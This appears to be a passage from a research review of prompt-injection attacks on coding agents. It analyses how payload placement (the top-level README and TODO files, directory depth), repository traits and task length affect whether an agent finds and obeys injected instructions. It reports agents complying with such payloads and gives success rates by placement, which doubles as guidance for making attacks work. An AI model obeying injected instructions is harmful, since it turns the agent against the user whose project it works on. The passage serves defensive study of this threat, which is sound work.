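| Low | 92.1% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
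| Medium | 90.1% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| High | 86.0% | 30.6% | 26.5% |

The agent nearly always opened the README, so most of the difference comes from whether it then obeyed the injected instructions. Since the file type and position stayed the same, something else about the repositories must have affected compliance.

Modularity may not be the cause, because the repositories also differed in programming language, and success ranged from 22% in Java projects to 50% in Ruby ones. Among the parts of the modularity score, use of configuration files was the strongest predictor of success, while splitting code across files and the amount of testing weren't significant predictors. Day and colleagues recommend modular code as a defense, but to support this they would need to test a project before and after making it more modular.

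A file's depth in the directory tree affected delivery more than compliance. In tests with the payload in source code, attacks succeeded 38% of the time at the second level, 24% at the third and 8.5% at the fourth. Compliance stayed near 40% down to the third level, so the drop between the second and third levels was mostly due to the agent opening fewer of the deeper files. At the fourth level, compliance also fell.

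### Why longer tasks lower success

Guo and colleagues found that attacks worked best in small coding projects.

| Size of the coding task | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short (one original task) | 23.8% | 20.7–27.2% |
| Medium (two or three) | 12.2% | 10.5–14.1% |
| Long (four or five) | 10.7% | 9.3–12.1% |

The drop from short to medium tasks is much too large to be due to chance, while medium and long tasks barely differ. But the short tasks were single tasks rather than combinations, so the groups differ in more than length.

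One difference is the mix of files. A larger project has more code and data files but still only one top-level README and one TODO list, and those two were the most effective places for a payload. The 12 original tasks supplied 17 code and data files, or about 1.4 each. If every project also had both documents and each type of file kept its average rate from the main experiment, the mix alone would produce:

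Short: (2 × 21.9 + 1.4 × 8.1) / 3.4 = 16%

Medium: (2 × 21.9 + 3.5 × 8.1) / 5.5 = 13%

Long: (2 × 21.9 + 6.3 × 8.1) / 8.3 = 11%

This would explain the whole gap between medium and long tasks and roughly a third of the gap between short and long tasks, but not why the short tasks reached 23.8%.

Task fit may explain some of the rest. In a project with a single task, an instruction in any file could plausibly concern that task, but in a project that combines several tasks, an instruction in one subtask's folder may look out of place.

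The agent's workload may also matter. An agent with five subtasks may put off an injected request and never return to it, whereas an agent with only one has less reason to delay. This would fit the finding that GPT-5.4 ignores most failed payloads rather than refusing them, but nobody has measured whether it ignores more of them in longer tasks.

Other material in the context might also dilute the payload. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports that an injection inside ordinary task material is harder to notice because the surrounding context dilutes it, but is often weaker too. Phan and colleagues' results suggest that extra text alone has little effect, so dilution may depend on whether the material gives the agent other things to do.

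Longer runs don't reliably protect an agent. In *INFUSE*, models that took more steps on harmless tasks tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within each model, run length had essentially no correlation with attack success across 21,532 runs. But a longer run gives the agent more chances to read the payload, and following a payload can itself add steps, so these effects could hide a drop in compliance as runs get longer.

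Researchers could separate these explanations by starting with one short task and planting the payload in the same file each time. They could then add either irrelevant text or extra subtasks, without changing how many places contain a payload. If only the subtasks reduced compliance, workload or fit would be a more likely explanation than dilution. Making the extra subtasks closely related to the payload would help distinguish workload from fit.
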